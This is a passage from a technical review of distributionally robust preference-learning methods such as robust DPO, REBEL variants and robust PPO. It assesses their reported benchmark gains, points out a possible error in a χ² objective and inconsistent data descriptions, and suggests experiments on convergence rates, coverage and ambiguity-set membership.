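| DPO | 72.1 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 1.4 |
| WDPO | 73.5 ± 1.6 | 74.2 ± 1.5 |
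| KLDPO | 74.1 ± 1.5 | 75.4 ± 1.4 |
| REBEL | 73.8 ± 1.5 | 75.0 ± 1.4 |
| REBEL, Wasserstein | 76.1 ± 1.4 | 76.9 ± 1.2 |
| REBEL, KL | 76.4 ± 1.3 | 77.3 ± 1.1 |
| REBEL, χ² | 77.3 ± 1.2 | 78.0 ± 1.1 |

WDPO and KLDPO gain between 1.3 and 2.5 points over DPO, which is small compared with the uncertainty in each figure. The gap of about five points between DPO and the χ² version of REBEL is clearer. Sahu and Wells write that all REBEL variants beat all DPO variants, but only the robust ones do, since ordinary REBEL is slightly behind KLDPO at both sizes. Their description of the data is also inconsistent. The main text says they trained on no HH-RLHF pairs, while the appendix describes a split in which everything outside the test set "forms the training set".

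The χ² result has a further problem. At each step the algorithm looks for the number u that minimises

$$u+\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{b}\sum_{i=1}^b\big(\max\{\ell_i-u,0\}\big)^2}.$$

Under Sahu and Wells's definition of χ² divergence, the factor 2ρ should be 1 + ρ. For a radius ρ below one half, the printed expression falls without limit as u decreases, so their program, which searches a finite list of candidate values of u, would return the lowest one. Each pair's weight is then proportional to the difference between its loss and that value, and the radius affects only the overall size of the step. If the experiments used a radius below one half, the best results in the table come from a reweighting rule that isn't the worst case over a χ² set.

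*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* has the most careful error estimates. It trains reward models based on the two-billion-parameter Gemma model on 400,000 comparisons and tests them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Over five runs, average accuracy is 72.3 ± 0.4 per cent without robustness and 72.9 ± 0.5 at ρ = 0.2. Accuracy on reasoning rises from 66.8 ± 1.8 to 71.4 ± 1.6, but accuracy on difficult chat comparisons falls from 45.0 ± 0.4 to 42.5 ± 0.6. The overall average drops to 61.0 at ρ = 0.4 and to 46.4 at ρ = 1.

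Robust DPO behaves quite differently in the same paper. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons from the training source rises with the radius, from 60.9 per cent for ordinary DPO to 64.5 per cent at ρ = 1. At that radius the adversary can put all the weight on the pair with the highest loss in each batch, which should be far too cautious when the population has not changed. A likelier explanation for the gain is that training on hard pairs helps the optimiser. On MT Bench, which differs from the training data, accuracy peaks at 64.4 per cent at ρ = 0.4, against 61.1 per cent for ordinary DPO.

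In a single run, robust PPO with ρ = 0.1 raised the RewardBench average from 48.7 to 52.3 per cent. Most of the increase came from the reasoning category, which gained ten points. One of the seven reasoning subsets rose from 14.1 to 38.3 per cent, while the other six got worse.

### Rates, coverage and membership in the set

None of these main experiments varies the number of comparisons while holding the rest fixed, so they provide no evidence about the rate in n. Sahu and Wells mention several dataset scales in their abstract, but the model and task change with the scale. A suitable experiment would freeze all but the last layer of a network, so that the policy is log-linear, and approximate the robust optimum with a very large sample. With a hundred times as many comparisons, the parameter error would fall to about a third at the slow rate and to a tenth at the fast rate. Finding the fast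 rate wouldn't contradict the theorem of Xu and colleagues, which gives only an upper bound.

The experiments also don't report the coverage constant λ, but the same frozen features could be used to estimate it. The smallest eigenvalue of the sample covariance of the feature differences takes little computation and estimates coverage under $P^\circ$. Since λ must hold for every distribution in the ambiguity set, including $P^\circ$, this estimate is an approximate upper limit on λ.

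The experiments also don't check whether the test population lies inside the set, although this would be easy in the emotion experiment. The completions in its comparison data stay the same and only the labels depend on α. Between α = 0.1 and α = 1, the label distribution for a pair changes most when one text scores 1 for fear and 0 for anger and the other the reverse. The KL divergence from the training labels to the test labels is then 0.37, so a KL set of radius 0.38 around $P^\circ$ must contain the shifted population. A developer could tune τ until the final weights correspond to that radius. The resulting certificate would cover the DPO loss on the given completions, but the experiment measures the reward of new texts that the policy generates. Membership in the set isn't defined for the leaderboard, because its benchmarks consist of tasks with correct answers, not preference pairs.
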